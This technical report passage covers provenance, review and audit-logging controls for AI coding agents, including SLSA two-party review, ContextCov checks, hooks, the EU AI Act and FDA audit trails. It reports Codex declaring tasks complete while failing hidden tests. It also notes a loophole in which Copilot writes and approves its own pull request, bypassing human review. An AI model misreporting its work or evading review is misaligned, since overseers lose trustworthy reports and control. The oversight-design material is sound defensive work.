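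The platform has to record all this at the time a branch changes in source provenance attestations, which are signed statements about who made a change, when, and which rules the platform enforced. SLSA leaves their format to each platform, but it prescribes the format of a shorter summary that gives the level a revision has reached. Without this summary, a revision counts as Level 0, so even a GitHub repository with every protection switched on stays at Level 0 until GitHub or another service issues the summaries. The specification also has a small inconsistency, because its list of permitted values for the summary stops at Level 3.

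### When one of the two parties is an agent

SLSA was late to add its fourth level, which requires two-party review. In April, SLSA (2025) said it had deferred the requirement because it was controversial in its community. The final text defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A change meets the requirement if its uploader and reviewer are two different trusted persons, or if two trusted persons review it.

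Suppose the developer gives PAY-318 to Copilot and one colleague approves the result. That satisfies a GitHub rule requiring one approval. Whether it satisfies SLSA depends on who counts as the uploader. If the developer does, because she started the task and is listed as co-author, two trusted persons have taken part. If Copilot does, the colleague is the only trusted person, because an agent cannot be one.

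The SLSA specification does not settle whether a developer who directs an agent counts as one of the two people who must agree to a change. The TMAP8 team would presumably count her, since it treats whoever directs the agent as the author. But a developer who asked for a spending limit hasn't thereby agreed to the code that implements it, so the safer reading is that she has to review the code before she counts. GitHub does not count her review toward the required approvals, so a team that wants GitHub to enforce two human reviews of Copilot's work has to require two approvals, which brings in a third person.

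GitHub does close the more obvious loophole, in which a developer requests a change from Copilot and then approves it alone. GitHub states on one page that she cannot approve the pull request, and on another that she can but her approval won't count towards the required number. The practical result is the same if the repository requires approvals. When an automation starts Copilot on a schedule or after an event, GitHub attributes the pull request to the person who created the automation, and she cannot approve it either.

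Since September 2026, GitHub has let Copilot's code review tool submit approvals that count towards the number a pull request requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval. According to AInauten's *Copilot code review*, GitHub has also extended automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own cloud agent.

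GitHub does not say in the September announcement whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it counts, a developer could request a change, let Copilot write and approve it, and merge it without a colleague seeing it. This would satisfy the repository's one-approval rule but fail SLSA's two-party review. A team can prevent this by leaving the option off, or at least by excluding files such as `refunds.py`.

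SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a rule, and a team might try to use this exemption for a coding agent. The specification's example is Dependabot, which updates software dependencies. A trusted robot works in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person can influence its identity or its code. A customer's employee can't alter Copilot's program, so Copilot might qualify on a literal reading, but she can determine what it writes with a single prompt. Since Level 4 exists to prevent one person from changing the software alone, the exemption makes little sense for an agent that takes open-ended instructions.

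### Agents that work under a person's name

Most of these protections depend on the platform knowing which account belongs to an agent and who directs it. *AgenTag* (2026), which tries to identify agents from their behaviour, calls the submitting account an unreliable sign of whether a person or an agent wrote a change.

Account names can greatly understate how much of a repository language models wrote. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a proof written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Language models produced all 2,778 commits in its repository. Accounts named after agents made 464 of them, and another 324 had a co-author trailer that named an agent. The remaining 1,990 commits, almost 72%, look like human work.

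In the early phase, developers ran agents in their own terminals, and the agents used whatever Git credentials were on the machine. Nobody intended to hide anything, and the team set up separate accounts and trailers only later. The record is easy to interpret because the project published an explanation of how it came about. A reader of a repository that mixes human and agent work would not have such an explanation.

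Separate agent accounts improve attribution but can weaken review. Suppose the developer runs an agent on her laptop that opens pull requests through an account called `shop-bot`. She then approves them from her own account. GitHub records who gave Copilot a task, but it has no such record for `shop-bot`, so it would treat her approval as independent. If the agent had used her account, GitHub would have blocked her from approving the pull request. A team that uses separate agent accounts therefore needs its own check that the approver didn't direct the agent, which requires the requester's name in the pull request or the session record.

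Researchers have tried to identify agents without relying on names. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, using 41 features such as the length of commit messages and the number of comments in the code. It identified the right agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. The task was narrower than the one a maintainer usually has, because all the pull requests came from known agents. *AgenTag* points out that nobody had yet shown that such methods can tell agents from people. The classifier may also have learned to recognise standard templates and "Generated with" lines, which a user can delete.

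### Default trailers, and a false one in VS Code

Vendors differ in whether their tools add a trailer by default. GitHub's cloud agent always marks its commits. Claude Code's 2025 releases added a co-author line for Claude unless users turned it off in the settings. In March 2026, VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, introduced the `git.addAICoAuthor` setting, which was off by default, so users who wanted a Copilot trailer had to turn it on.

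According to It's FOSS, a VS Code developer merged a one-line change on 16 April that switched the default from "off" to "all", without a release note. Commits by people who had never touched the setting began to include the line "Co-authored-by: Copilot". Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the line appeared even where Copilot had not helped and where users had disabled the editor's AI features. The developer who approved the change apologised publicly. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*.

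A co-author trailer used to be fairly good evidence of AI use, even though a missing one meant little. In commits made with the affected versions of VS Code, the trailer is unreliable evidence too. A contributor to a project that bans AI-written code could have to explain a trailer she never saw. The update cannot correct these commits, so a project could remove a false trailer only by rewriting its history.

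`Agent-Logs-Url` is less prone to this error because it links to a session that a reader can open, whereas the VS Code trailer contained nothing to check. Vendors could reduce both kinds of error by having the tool write a trailer only when it has recorded an edit in that commit, and include the session's URL.

### Which model and which instructions

Even a correct trailer identifies the agent only loosely. "Copilot" can run on different models, and its behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and settings. An investigator who wants to know why an agent made a mistake needs to know which model and configuration it was using at the time.

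The same problem arises when a company releases its own AI system. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, the independent researcher Rashid Azarang graded the documentation of 47 delivery platforms. Twenty of them, such as GitHub Actions and GitLab CI, build and release software. The other 27, such as Amazon Bedrock and OpenAI's platform, serve models or run agents. Azarang asked whether each platform's standard record contains four kinds of information by default.

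| Recorded by default | Build and release (20 platforms) | Models and agents (27 platforms) |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the released file or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where the released item came from | 0 | 11 |
| Hash covering model version, instructions, tools and settings | 0 | 0 |

No platform recorded the last item by default. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms gave all or most of the configuration a fixed name or version number. This is useful, but what the name or number refers to can change while the label stays the same. In Google's Vertex AI, a saved revision of an agent contains the storage addresses of its parts, so the content at those addresses can still change. On Vercel, a team can change a routing rule so that a different model answers under the same deployment. A hash of the full configuration would expose such a change at once.

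Azarang began the work after finding the fault in a real release process, where a gate meant to block releases without test evidence had let one through. The field identifying the tested system was empty in all 14 evidence records. The one other identifier that survived was the same for two different releases, so nobody could show from the records that the company had tested the version it released.

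These results have some weaknesses. The survey covers what vendors document, which may differ from what their systems record. Claude did both rounds of grading, and although it did not see the first grades during the second round, it could have made the same mistakes in both. Azarang alone settled the disagreements. On the last row, the most important one, the two grades matched for 43 of 47 platforms, and the second grade was stricter for the other four. The platforms are also changing quickly. Anthropic now numbers the versions of its managed agents, including their models, instructions and tools, while OpenAI had scheduled its prompt versioning to shut down on 30 November 2026.

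A second part of the study compared the release promises of 30 public repositories with what an outsider could verify. Fifteen had adopted tools for signed attestations, but seven of those published only source code on GitHub and put the finished programs elsewhere, so nobody could check the promised link on the release page. Of the seven whose releases Azarang could measure, five fully matched what was promised.

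Coding agents are in a slightly better position than the systems in the survey, because part of their configuration is often in the repository, and an investigator can recover the exact text of AGENTS.md from the commit. Azarang says that ordinary source records are enough when the instructions are in the repository and the model and tools are fixed. With a hosted agent, however, the vendor can change the model, its built-in instructions and its tools between two sessions. The shop could ask for the exact model version in every session record and add the agent's configuration files to the repository. How much it can record of the vendor's own instructions depends on what the vendor chooses to publish.

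## ContextCov: turning written rules into automatic checks

An investigator can recover AGENTS.md from a commit to see what the team told the agent, but the file doesn't show whether the agent followed it. ContextCov, a research tool from the University of Washington, turns such a file into small programs that check the agent's work during the task. Sharma (2026) describes the tool and compares it with two other ways of applying the same rules.

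### From a sentence to a check

The meaning of a rule often depends on the headings above it. In Sharma's example, the instruction "Use pytest" (a testing tool for Python) appears under "Testing", within the "Backend" section. Without those headings, a program might apply the rule to the whole project, including parts written in other languages. ContextCov therefore reads the file as a tree and stores the path of headings above each rule. A language model then rewrites "Use pytest" as a full sentence that applies only to backend tests.

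ContextCov also gives each rule an identifier calculated from its text and heading path. When a developer edits one section of the file, the tool generates new checks only for that section.

The model next sorts each rule into one of four types. Sharma illustrates them with the instruction file of VS Code:

| Type of rule | Example | How ContextCov checks it | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
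| Process | Never use `npm run compile` | Intercepts the command | Blocks the command |
| Source code | No brackets around a single function parameter | Searches the code's syntax tree | Reports the file and line |
| Architecture, clear-cut | Only certain subfolders may contain new files | Searches a graph of the project's modules | Reports the file |
| Architecture, open to interpretation | A component must not use another component's storage keys | Asks a language model | Warns |

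A command line finds programs by searching a list of folders in order. To intercept commands, ContextCov puts its own folder first in the list and fills it with a stand-in for each program it monitors. When the agent runs `npm`, the stand-in starts instead and checks the command against the rules. It then either runs the real `npm` or stops with a message that names the broken rule. The agent reads this message like any other error and can try a different command.

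A syntax tree represents code by its structure, so a check can find every call to a function without matching its name in a comment. A dependency graph shows which module imports which. A check can search it for a forbidden link, such as one from the user interface to the database, or for modules that depend on each other in a circle.

A coding agent writes these checks in Python and tests them before the tool accepts them. For the fourth type, the agent writes instructions for a reviewing model, whose verdicts only produce warnings because they are less certain.

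Developers can read and edit the finished checks, so they can see how the model interpreted their rules. If the wording is ambiguous, ContextCov chooses the strict reading. For example, the rule "Use pnpm" blocks three competing package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a developer will notice a false alarm and make the rule more precise, while missed violations accumulate.

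*TellOnce* (2026) describes a more cautious system, which learns lasting rules from a user's corrections. Its compiler must preserve a rule's conditions and exceptions, and it tests each check on three to nine cases, including some where the rule does not apply. If it cannot validate a check, it leaves the rule as guidance for the agent. Which approach is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, wrongly blocking a force push delays the team by a few minutes, which is less harmful than losing part of its history to a push that should have been blocked.

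### The test on 300 programming tasks

Sharma tested ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. Each report comes with tests that show whether a fix works. The bugs are older than AGENTS.md, so Sharma had a model write a rule file for each project from its contribution guides and tool settings. ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks, including 296 on processes and 241 on source code.

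The agent, OpenCode with GPT-5.2, attempted every task under three setups. In the first, it had only the rule file. In the second, another model compared each patch with the rule file and wrote feedback, which Sharma calls reflection. In the third, the feedback came from ContextCov's checks. The second and third setups allowed at most five rounds of feedback.

| | Rule file only | Model reflection | ContextCov |
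|---|---|---|---|
| Patches without a violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Average violations per patch | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average feedback rounds | – | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Average time spent on feedback | – | 134 s | 28 s |
| Average total time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

ContextCov used its own checks to determine which patches were compliant. The third agent could therefore revise its work until those checks found no more violations, while the other two agents never saw the violations found in their patches. The 88.3% is good evidence that an agent can fix what a check reports, but weaker evidence that the patches followed the rules as the maintainers meant them.

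Sharma also had the reflection model grade the final patches, and its grades showed almost no improvement. It found no fault with 30.1% of the patches made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the rule file alone. Sharma concludes that this model looks for different things than the first grader. That may be true, but only people who know the projects could say which grader's judgments were closer to the written rules.

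The 50.3% for reflection needs particular caution. Sharma reports identical results for these patches under both graders, with 151 of 300 clean and an average of 1.01 complaints. The graders disagreed widely about the other patches, so the exact match is surprising and could be a reporting error. The comparison with the rule file alone does not depend on this figure.

To test the checks' accuracy, Sharma ran them on the projects' existing code, where they reported 5,435 violations. Human reviewers confirmed 82.81% of a random sample of 384, so about one report in six was a false alarm. The paper calls this figure "extraction precision", but the figure does not measure how many rules ContextCov missed or whether the checks that reported nothing would work.

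ContextCov solved 172 tasks, 13 more than the agent with only the rule file. The p-value is 0.031 for this difference and 0.046 for the difference from reflection. Sharma made three such comparisons without correcting for their number, and a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.017. The gain is therefore tentative, though the results suggest that the checks hindered the agent little. Django and SymPy account for most of the gain. In pylint, which had the most checks, the number of solved tasks fell from three of six to none, but six tasks are too few to show that the checks caused the drop.

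Feedback from ContextCov needed about a third as much model input as reflection did. The paper's headline figure of 3.4 times lower cost is per solved task. Compared with the rule file alone, ContextCov added about 94 seconds, or 29%, to the average task. These figures don't include generating the checks, which is done once.

### Evidence on commit and disclosure rules

None of the rules Sharma quotes concerns traceability. The study also grades patches, which have no commit message, ticket or branch history. The 88.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well compiled checks would enforce a rule on trace metadata.

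The SWE-CC benchmark covers such rules in the same 12 projects. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, compiled 823 rules from the projects' own documentation, including 40 on Git and commits and 37 on AI-assisted contributions. The agents had to fix the bug, make commits and write a pull request. The checks graded the finished work and gave the agents no feedback.

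Each check has two parts. The first selects the cases the rule applies to, such as every commit the agent made, and the second tests them. For example, the second part of a SymPy check tests whether the first line of the commit message has at most 71 characters. An agent that makes no commit gets "not applicable" instead of a pass, which avoids a weakness of ANCHOR's scoring.

| Subject of the rules | Compliance with a link to the documentation | Compliance with all rules in one local file |
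|---|---|---|
| Git and commits | 60–63% | 87–90% |
| Pull-request and release metadata | 36–40% | 52–59% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 15–21% | 27–31% |

The ranges cover two agent tools, each averaged over four models. When given only a link to the documentation, agents tried to open it in 28.9% of runs, although their instructions told them to. Collecting the rules in one file helped most with commits. Agents still broke most of the rules on AI-assisted contributions, which fits the low unaided disclosure rates in RepoComplianceBench.

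These rates depend on how accurately the checks reflect the written rules. Two experienced engineers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150 checks, but Dang and colleagues classify 64% of all their checks as approximations. A check written for one project also may not suit another. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask prohibits one.

### Three traceability rules as checks

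The following checks illustrate how the refund team could apply the method. ContextCov did not generate them, and nobody has measured how often they would be wrong.

The first rule is that every commit must name a ticket:

```
when a commit message is ready:
    if no line has the form "Ticket: PAY-<number>":
        block: "Add the ticket, for example Ticket: PAY-318"
```

Git can run this check after the agent writes the message and before the commit exists, according to the hook order given by Tower, a Git client maker, so the agent can add a missing ticket without rewriting history. The check would raise a false alarm when the agent merges the latest main branch into its own, because Git writes that merge's message without a ticket. It would also wrongly pass a commit that cites PAY-319, a real ticket about something else. Looking up the number in the team's ticket system would only prove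 that the ticket exists.

The second rule bans force pushes to branches that other people use:

```
before a push:
    for each branch in the push:
        old = latest commit on the server
        new = commit that would replace it
        if old exists and old is not an ancestor of new:
            block: "This push would remove commits from the branch"
```

This check tests the effect of the push, so it does not depend on the wording of the command. It cannot detect whether anyone else uses the branch. Like ContextCov, it applies the strict reading, and it would wrongly stop an agent from tidying a branch that nobody else has seen. It would miss the squash in the first refund variant if the agent combined its three commits before first pushing them, because no commits would disappear from the server.

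The third rule is that nobody may remove a call to the audit log:

```
before a commit:
    for each function in a changed file:
        old = number of audit.write calls in the last commit
        new = number of audit.write calls now
        if new < old:
            block: "An audit call is missing from this function"
```

This would have caught the deleted line in the refund function. Sharma's source checks receive only the current version of a file, so the team would also have to supply the previous one. The team could instead rephrase the rule as a requirement, such as "Every function that pays out money must call `audit.write`", and keep a list of those functions.

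The check would raise a false alarm if the agent moved the call into a helper function that the refund function still uses, because the count would fall even though the shop still logged the same events. It would also miss an edit that keeps the call but no longer passes the clerk's name to it. A test of the log entry itself would catch that mistake and accept the helper function.

Before switching on any of these checks, the team could test it on three cases, as Dang and colleagues did with theirs. For the ticket rule, the cases would be a commit with a ticket, a commit without one, and a session with no commit.

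### Built-in controls and hooks

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) checked whether the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files had matching controls in Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% did, depending on how closely the control had to fit. "Never run npm publish" has a match because a permission rule can block that command. A ban on putting customers' secrets in logs has none, since enforcing it requires judging what counts as a secret.

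Yan calls the rule file a "write-only channel" because a developer who adds a rule gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it. The percentages apply only to rules that Yan's keyword search found. In a sample that a person read in full, the search found about two thirds of the rules. By Yan's standard, probably none of the three refund rules has a complete match. The ticket and audit rules require a program that reads messages or compares versions of a file, and a simple ban on a command would apply to private and shared branches alike.

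Hooks can fill this gap. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, when a hook blocks a command in Claude Code, the agent sees the reason. If the hook doesn't block it, the usual permission process continues. A separate Anthropic guide provides a script that blocks edits to a list of protected files. The refund team could add the files containing the checks to that list.

A team that copies a check from one system to another must make sure it reports failure in the way the new system expects. ContextCov's stand-in exits with code 1, which stops the command because the real program never starts. Crosley (2026) warns in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that code 2 blocks an action in Claude Code but code 1 does not, so a copied check that still exits with code 1 could detect a violation without preventing it. The team should test each hook with a deliberate violation after installing it and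 after every update.

### A gate that requires provenance

The ticket check accepts any number in the right format. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* proposes a gate for engineering models, which are machine-readable descriptions of a system's parts and requirements. This gate requires much more information about where an entry came from than the ticket check does.

The paper's example is a public model of Apollo 11. According to the model, the rocket's first stage needs at least 34,500 kilonewtons of thrust, but its five engines provide 6,770 each, or 33,850 in total. The model includes no warning about the shortfall and no explanation of why the designers chose five engines instead of four or six.

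The proposed gate would refuse any entry that fails one of eight conditions. These include the following:

- A value must refer to its source or carry an explicit "unresolved" marker.
- An AI system must sign its entries, which then wait in quarantine.
- Someone other than the proposer must approve an entry before it leaves quarantine, and the record must give the reviewer, decision and date. For less critical entries, a standing policy with spot checks can replace this review.
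- A safety-critical value needs a complete record of its origin and a working link to the evidence.
- Anyone who downgrades a value, for example from "verified" to "assumption", must give a reason.

If the shop applied this to its code, the agent could not add the 500-euro limit without citing PAY-318, signing the entry and waiting for a reviewer. The provenance gate refuses anything that lacks the required record, whereas ContextCov allows anything that no rule forbids.

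The paper acknowledges that careless reviews and coordinated false statements would pass even with all eight conditions. Links that work but do not lead to the right evidence would also pass. The planned evaluation would count approvals with no review record, but not careless reviews.

The agent would draft its own metadata, so it could also satisfy the first condition by marking nearly every value as unresolved. The evaluation would track how often this happens.

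Nobody has built the gate yet. The only experiment tested how AI systems read such a model. Three commercial language models each answered 15 questions about the Apollo design. When they were given handwritten provenance data and told to respect it, one of their 45 answers was unsupported. This suggests that good provenance helps a reader, but the experiment didn't test whether a gate would produce it.

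### Rule files compared with enforced permissions

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports an experiment with both a rule file and a filter. An independent researcher gave coding agents small programming tasks, some of which gave them a chance to do something forbidden. The filter, which used no language model, sat in front of a simulated service and refused requests on a fixed list. Agents tried to make such a request in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rule file and twice with it, and the filter blocked every attempt.

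The experiment does not show what the rule file would have achieved alone, because a script error left the filter active in every run at these boundaries that compared the file with no file. Five attempts by one agent would also have been too few for a firm comparison. The file may have had some influence, since the agent used credentials it had found in all five runs without the file but could not use any in the five runs with it.

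The clearer result is that agents interpret the same rules differently. The file's rules required agents to follow each task exactly and also to add a safeguard against repeated requests, and on some tasks these requirements conflicted. Three agents followed the task. Codex applied the safeguard strictly, and its score on the researcher's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported the task complete when its code passed the tests it had written itself but failed more than half of the hidden ones.

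A compiled check would apply the same reading of a rule to every agent, but that reading could be wrong. Because ContextCov favors strict readings, it might have applied Codex's interpretation to all four agents. A developer who reads the generated check before turning it on could catch a wrong reading.

The filter also worked only because the researcher could list the forbidden requests in advance. For the refund team, the audit call is the hardest item to list, because only someone who knows the shop's duties can say which log entries the code must keep writing. A force push is easier to list because it is dangerous in almost any project.

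## The EU AI Act and audit logging in the code agents change

For some products, the law helps determine which events the code must log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

### What high-risk systems must log, and from when

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 gives no list of events. The log must cover whatever is relevant for three purposes:

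- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market
- monitoring by the organisation that uses the system

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. They must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events matter. For applicant-ranking software, these would probably include each score, the software version that produced it, and any decision by a recruiter to override it. Article 12 does not require the log to be append-only or specify who may change an entry.

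The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics (Annex III of the Act) must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law (Annex I) from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also mentions a grace period for some older systems.

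Cars and aircraft are mostly outside this timetable. The Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, leaves them to their sectoral laws, which are to include corresponding requirements "in due course".

### When the Act applies to an agent's work

| Situation | Example | What Article 12 requires |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent writes code for a high-risk system | Software that ranks job applicants | The finished software must be able to log relevant events; the coding session is not covered |
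| An agent is part of a high-risk system | A recruitment service whose agent writes and runs a new screening script for each vacancy | The service must be able to log the agent's relevant actions while it runs |
| A coding agent writes ordinary software | The shop's refund function | Nothing |

In the first situation, the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Using a coding agent does not shift the duty to the agent's vendor. If the agent deletes a required log call and nobody notices, the provider releases a product that does not comply with the law.

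The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Removing required logging after release seems to fit this definition, and it would also remove some of the evidence that is supposed to reveal such modifications.

Article 12 does not require the company to keep the agent's session transcript. Some engineering guidance applies Article 12 more broadly. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* lists experiment tracking and data versioning among the practices that support it, because they help trace unwanted behaviour back to the training data. Such records are useful, and the Act's separate quality management rules may be a reason to keep them, but Article 12 is about tracing how the system functions.

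In the second situation, the agent's execution trail becomes part of the product's log. A company that builds the recruitment service around another vendor's model is still responsible for the service's logging. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of a system built on it, because the Act regulates them under different chapters.

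They also sort agents into nine categories by use. Recruitment agents are high-risk. For coding agents, they list transparency duties but no high-risk classification. They add the Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into products with digital elements. The classification depends on the agent's field, what it does there and whose rights it affects, so the same model can be high-risk in one product and not in another.

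The refund function is not an AI system, whether a person or a coding agent wrote it. Accounting law or a contract may still require the shop to keep the function's audit log.

### Whether an agent's own log would be enough

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use, for example because it accumulates memories. Without a way to trace these changes, nobody can tell normal adaptation from a substantial modification.

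This argument applies to the recruitment service in the second row of the table. Suppose its agent starts ranking career changers lower in March than it did in January. A log with only the entry "script executed" would not explain the difference. The service would have to store each generated script, along with the model version, the instructions and the contents of the agent's memory.

The argument is much weaker when an agent only writes code for a high-risk system. The agent's behavior may well drift from one session to the next, but the ranking software it helped write changes only when the company releases new code, and Git records those changes.

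*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues instead that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a recruiter who approves every ranking within two seconds would still leave a flawless technical log. Article 12 expressly requires the names of the people involved only for biometric identification, so for other systems the argument depends on how broadly one reads "events relevant for" identifying risks.

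That question is still open. As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues had found no guidance on agents from the EU's AI Office, and the European standard that will cover logging was a confidential draft.

### The FDA's rule on audit trails

An older American rule is much more specific about how an audit log must work. Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations dates from 1997 and covers electronic records that companies keep under FDA rules, such as data from drug trials. Section 11.10(e), in eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes to a record must not "obscure previously recorded information."

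Gabriel Buta writes on the blog of ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, that this is one of the most poorly implemented requirements in the field. Many teams log only who changed what and when, overlooking the requirements that the trail be secure and that earlier information remain visible.

The refund team is not subject to Part 11, but it could borrow the wording for its own rules:

| Wording of 11.10(e) | Constraint on an agent's edits |
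|---|---|
| "secure" | Do not give the application permission to change or delete audit entries |
| "computer-generated", "independently record" | Take the actor from the login and the time from the server, never from what the user types |
| "time-stamped" | Keep the time field in every entry |
| "create, modify, or delete" | Write an entry wherever code changes a record, including imports and batch jobs |
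| "shall not obscure" | Only append entries, and store the old value with the new one |
| Keep the trail at least as long as the record | Do not shorten the retention period or add a job that clears old entries |

Section 11.10(e) mentions only the date and time of operators' actions and does not list the operator's identity as a field, but a trail without it would be of little use to an investigator. *The Audit Trail Advantage* (Brandt, 2014) quotes guidance that new audit information must not overwrite existing data, which supports the append-only reading. The refund itself may still change, as long as the trail shows what it was before.

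Part 11 also covers a little of the development record by requiring companies to keep an audit trail of changes to the system's documentation. If an agent updates the operating manual, that edit needs a dated record. Git history could provide one, as long as nobody rewrites it.

In AGENTS.md, the team's rules might read:

```
Audit log
- Only append entries. Never update or delete them.
- Every entry needs the actor, time, old value and new value.
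- Do not remove or bypass audit.write, or make it optional.
- Any new code that changes a refund must write an entry.
- If a task conflicts with these rules, stop and ask.
```

### How agents change logging in practice

AI coding agents often fail to follow instructions about logging. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in the same 81 projects. They found an issue or a rule file for 1,308 of the agent pull requests, but only 61 of these came with an instruction about logging. Agents followed 5 of the 15 instructions in issues, which appears to be the basis for the paper's headline figure of 67% non-compliance. Agents added logging in 3 of the 36 pull requests whose rule files included an instruction to add it.

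The last figure may make the agents look less compliant than they are. A standing rule to log errors doesn't apply to a pull request that adds no error handling, and some of the agents may never have loaded the file.

When instructions are not taken into account, agents changed logging less often than people did in 45 of the 77 projects that had any logging changes. Agents handled errors much as people did, but in about a quarter of the projects, people made more use of the INFO level, which developers use for normal events. Looking more closely, Ouatiti and colleagues found that messages confirming a completed operation were more common in code by people. If the same habit extends to audit logging, an agent would be more likely to record a failed refund than a successful one.

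People also made 72.5% of the later changes to logging in the agents' pull requests, usually without a review comment. This share may be too high, because the study used the commit author to identify who made each change, so it counted an agent using a developer's account as a person.

In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 735 real removals of logging code in Python and Java projects by hand. The most common reason was simplification or refactoring, with 227 cases (30.9%), compared with 128 for changed product requirements. Only 17 removals were meant to protect sensitive information.

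They then turned 387 of these cases into tasks for coding agents. Each agent received the source file and the purpose of the change, and was told to remove at least one piece of logging code, but not which one. Across eight combinations of agent and model, the agents removed the same code as the developers and changed nothing else in only 11.1% to 19.6% of tasks. In 49.9% to 64.9% of tasks, they removed logging that the developers had kept. Nearly all the resulting files were still valid code, so a syntax check would not have revealed the loss.

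The developers' version was not always the only sensible one, and an agent with so little context had to guess. When Claude Code also received the commit message and any available discussion, its match rate doubled from 11.1% to 22.2%. A team that wants an agent to reduce noisy logging should therefore specify which logs to remove, especially if audit entries go through the same logger.

Neither study measures audit logging, and no published study seems to. Ouatiti and colleagues searched for standard logger names, so they would not have counted a call to `audit.write`. The models they mention, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. Yuan and colleagues used newer models but asked for removals, so their results do not show how often agents remove logging by accident. Researchers could measure this by having agents refactor programs with audit logs, running the same operations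 before and after, and comparing the entries.

### A refactoring that passes its tests

An audit entry can disappear even if the agent never deletes a log call. Suppose the shop's code for cancelling refunds looks like this:

```python
def cancel_refund(refund, clerk):
    old_status = refund.status
    refund.status = "cancelled"
    db.save(refund)
    audit.write(record=refund.id, actor=clerk.id,
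                old=old_status, new="cancelled")

def cancel_all(refunds, clerk):
    for refund in refunds:
        cancel_refund(refund, clerk)
```

`cancel_all` is slow because it saves each refund separately. A developer asks the agent to speed it up, and the agent replaces the loop with a single database command:

```python
def cancel_all(refunds, clerk):
    db.update_all(refunds, status="cancelled")
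```

The existing test cancels two refunds and checks their status:

```python
def test_cancel_all():
    cancel_all([refund_a, refund_b], clerk)
    assert db.status(refund_a) == "cancelled"
    assert db.status(refund_b) == "cancelled"
```

It passes before and after the change. Any test that a single cancellation writes an audit entry also passes, because `cancel_refund` is unchanged. But the shop no longer records who cancelled refunds in bulk. An automated check that counts audit calls in each function would also miss this, since `cancel_all` never contained one. The only visible clue is that `cancel_all` no longer uses its `clerk` argument, and an agent cleaning up the code might remove the argument too.

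The test that catches the loss looks at the audit log itself:

```python
def test_cancel_all_is_audited():
    earlier = audit.entries()
    cancel_all([refund_a, refund_b], clerk)
    later = audit.entries()

    assert later[:len(earlier)] == earlier

    new = later[len(earlier):]
    assert [(e.record, e.actor, e.old, e.new) for e in new] == [
        (refund_a.id, clerk.id, "pending", "cancelled"),
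        (refund_b.id, clerk.id, "pending", "cancelled"),
    ]
    assert all(e.time for e in new)
```

The first assertion checks that the function has only appended to the log. This check is only valid if the test log already contains an entry and `audit.entries()` reads a fresh copy from the database each time. The remaining assertions check that each cancellation has one entry with the right clerk, the old and new status, and a time. With the agent's version, `new` is empty and the test fails.

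This test protects only `cancel_all`. If an agent later adds a function that cancels all of a customer's refunds, somebody has to remember to write another test for it.

### One component for all audit entries

A more durable solution is to put every change to a refund's status through one component, which also writes the audit entry:

```python
def change_status(refunds, new_status, actor):
    with db.transaction():
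        old = db.lock_and_read_status(refunds)
        db.update_all(refunds, status=new_status)
        audit.write_all(refunds, actor=actor.id,
                        old=old, new=new_status)
```

Both `cancel_refund` and `cancel_all` now call `change_status`. The bulk version is still fast because the component updates all the refunds together and writes their audit entries together. The transaction saves both the change and its audit entries, or neither. However, this means a fault in the audit log will also stop refunds.

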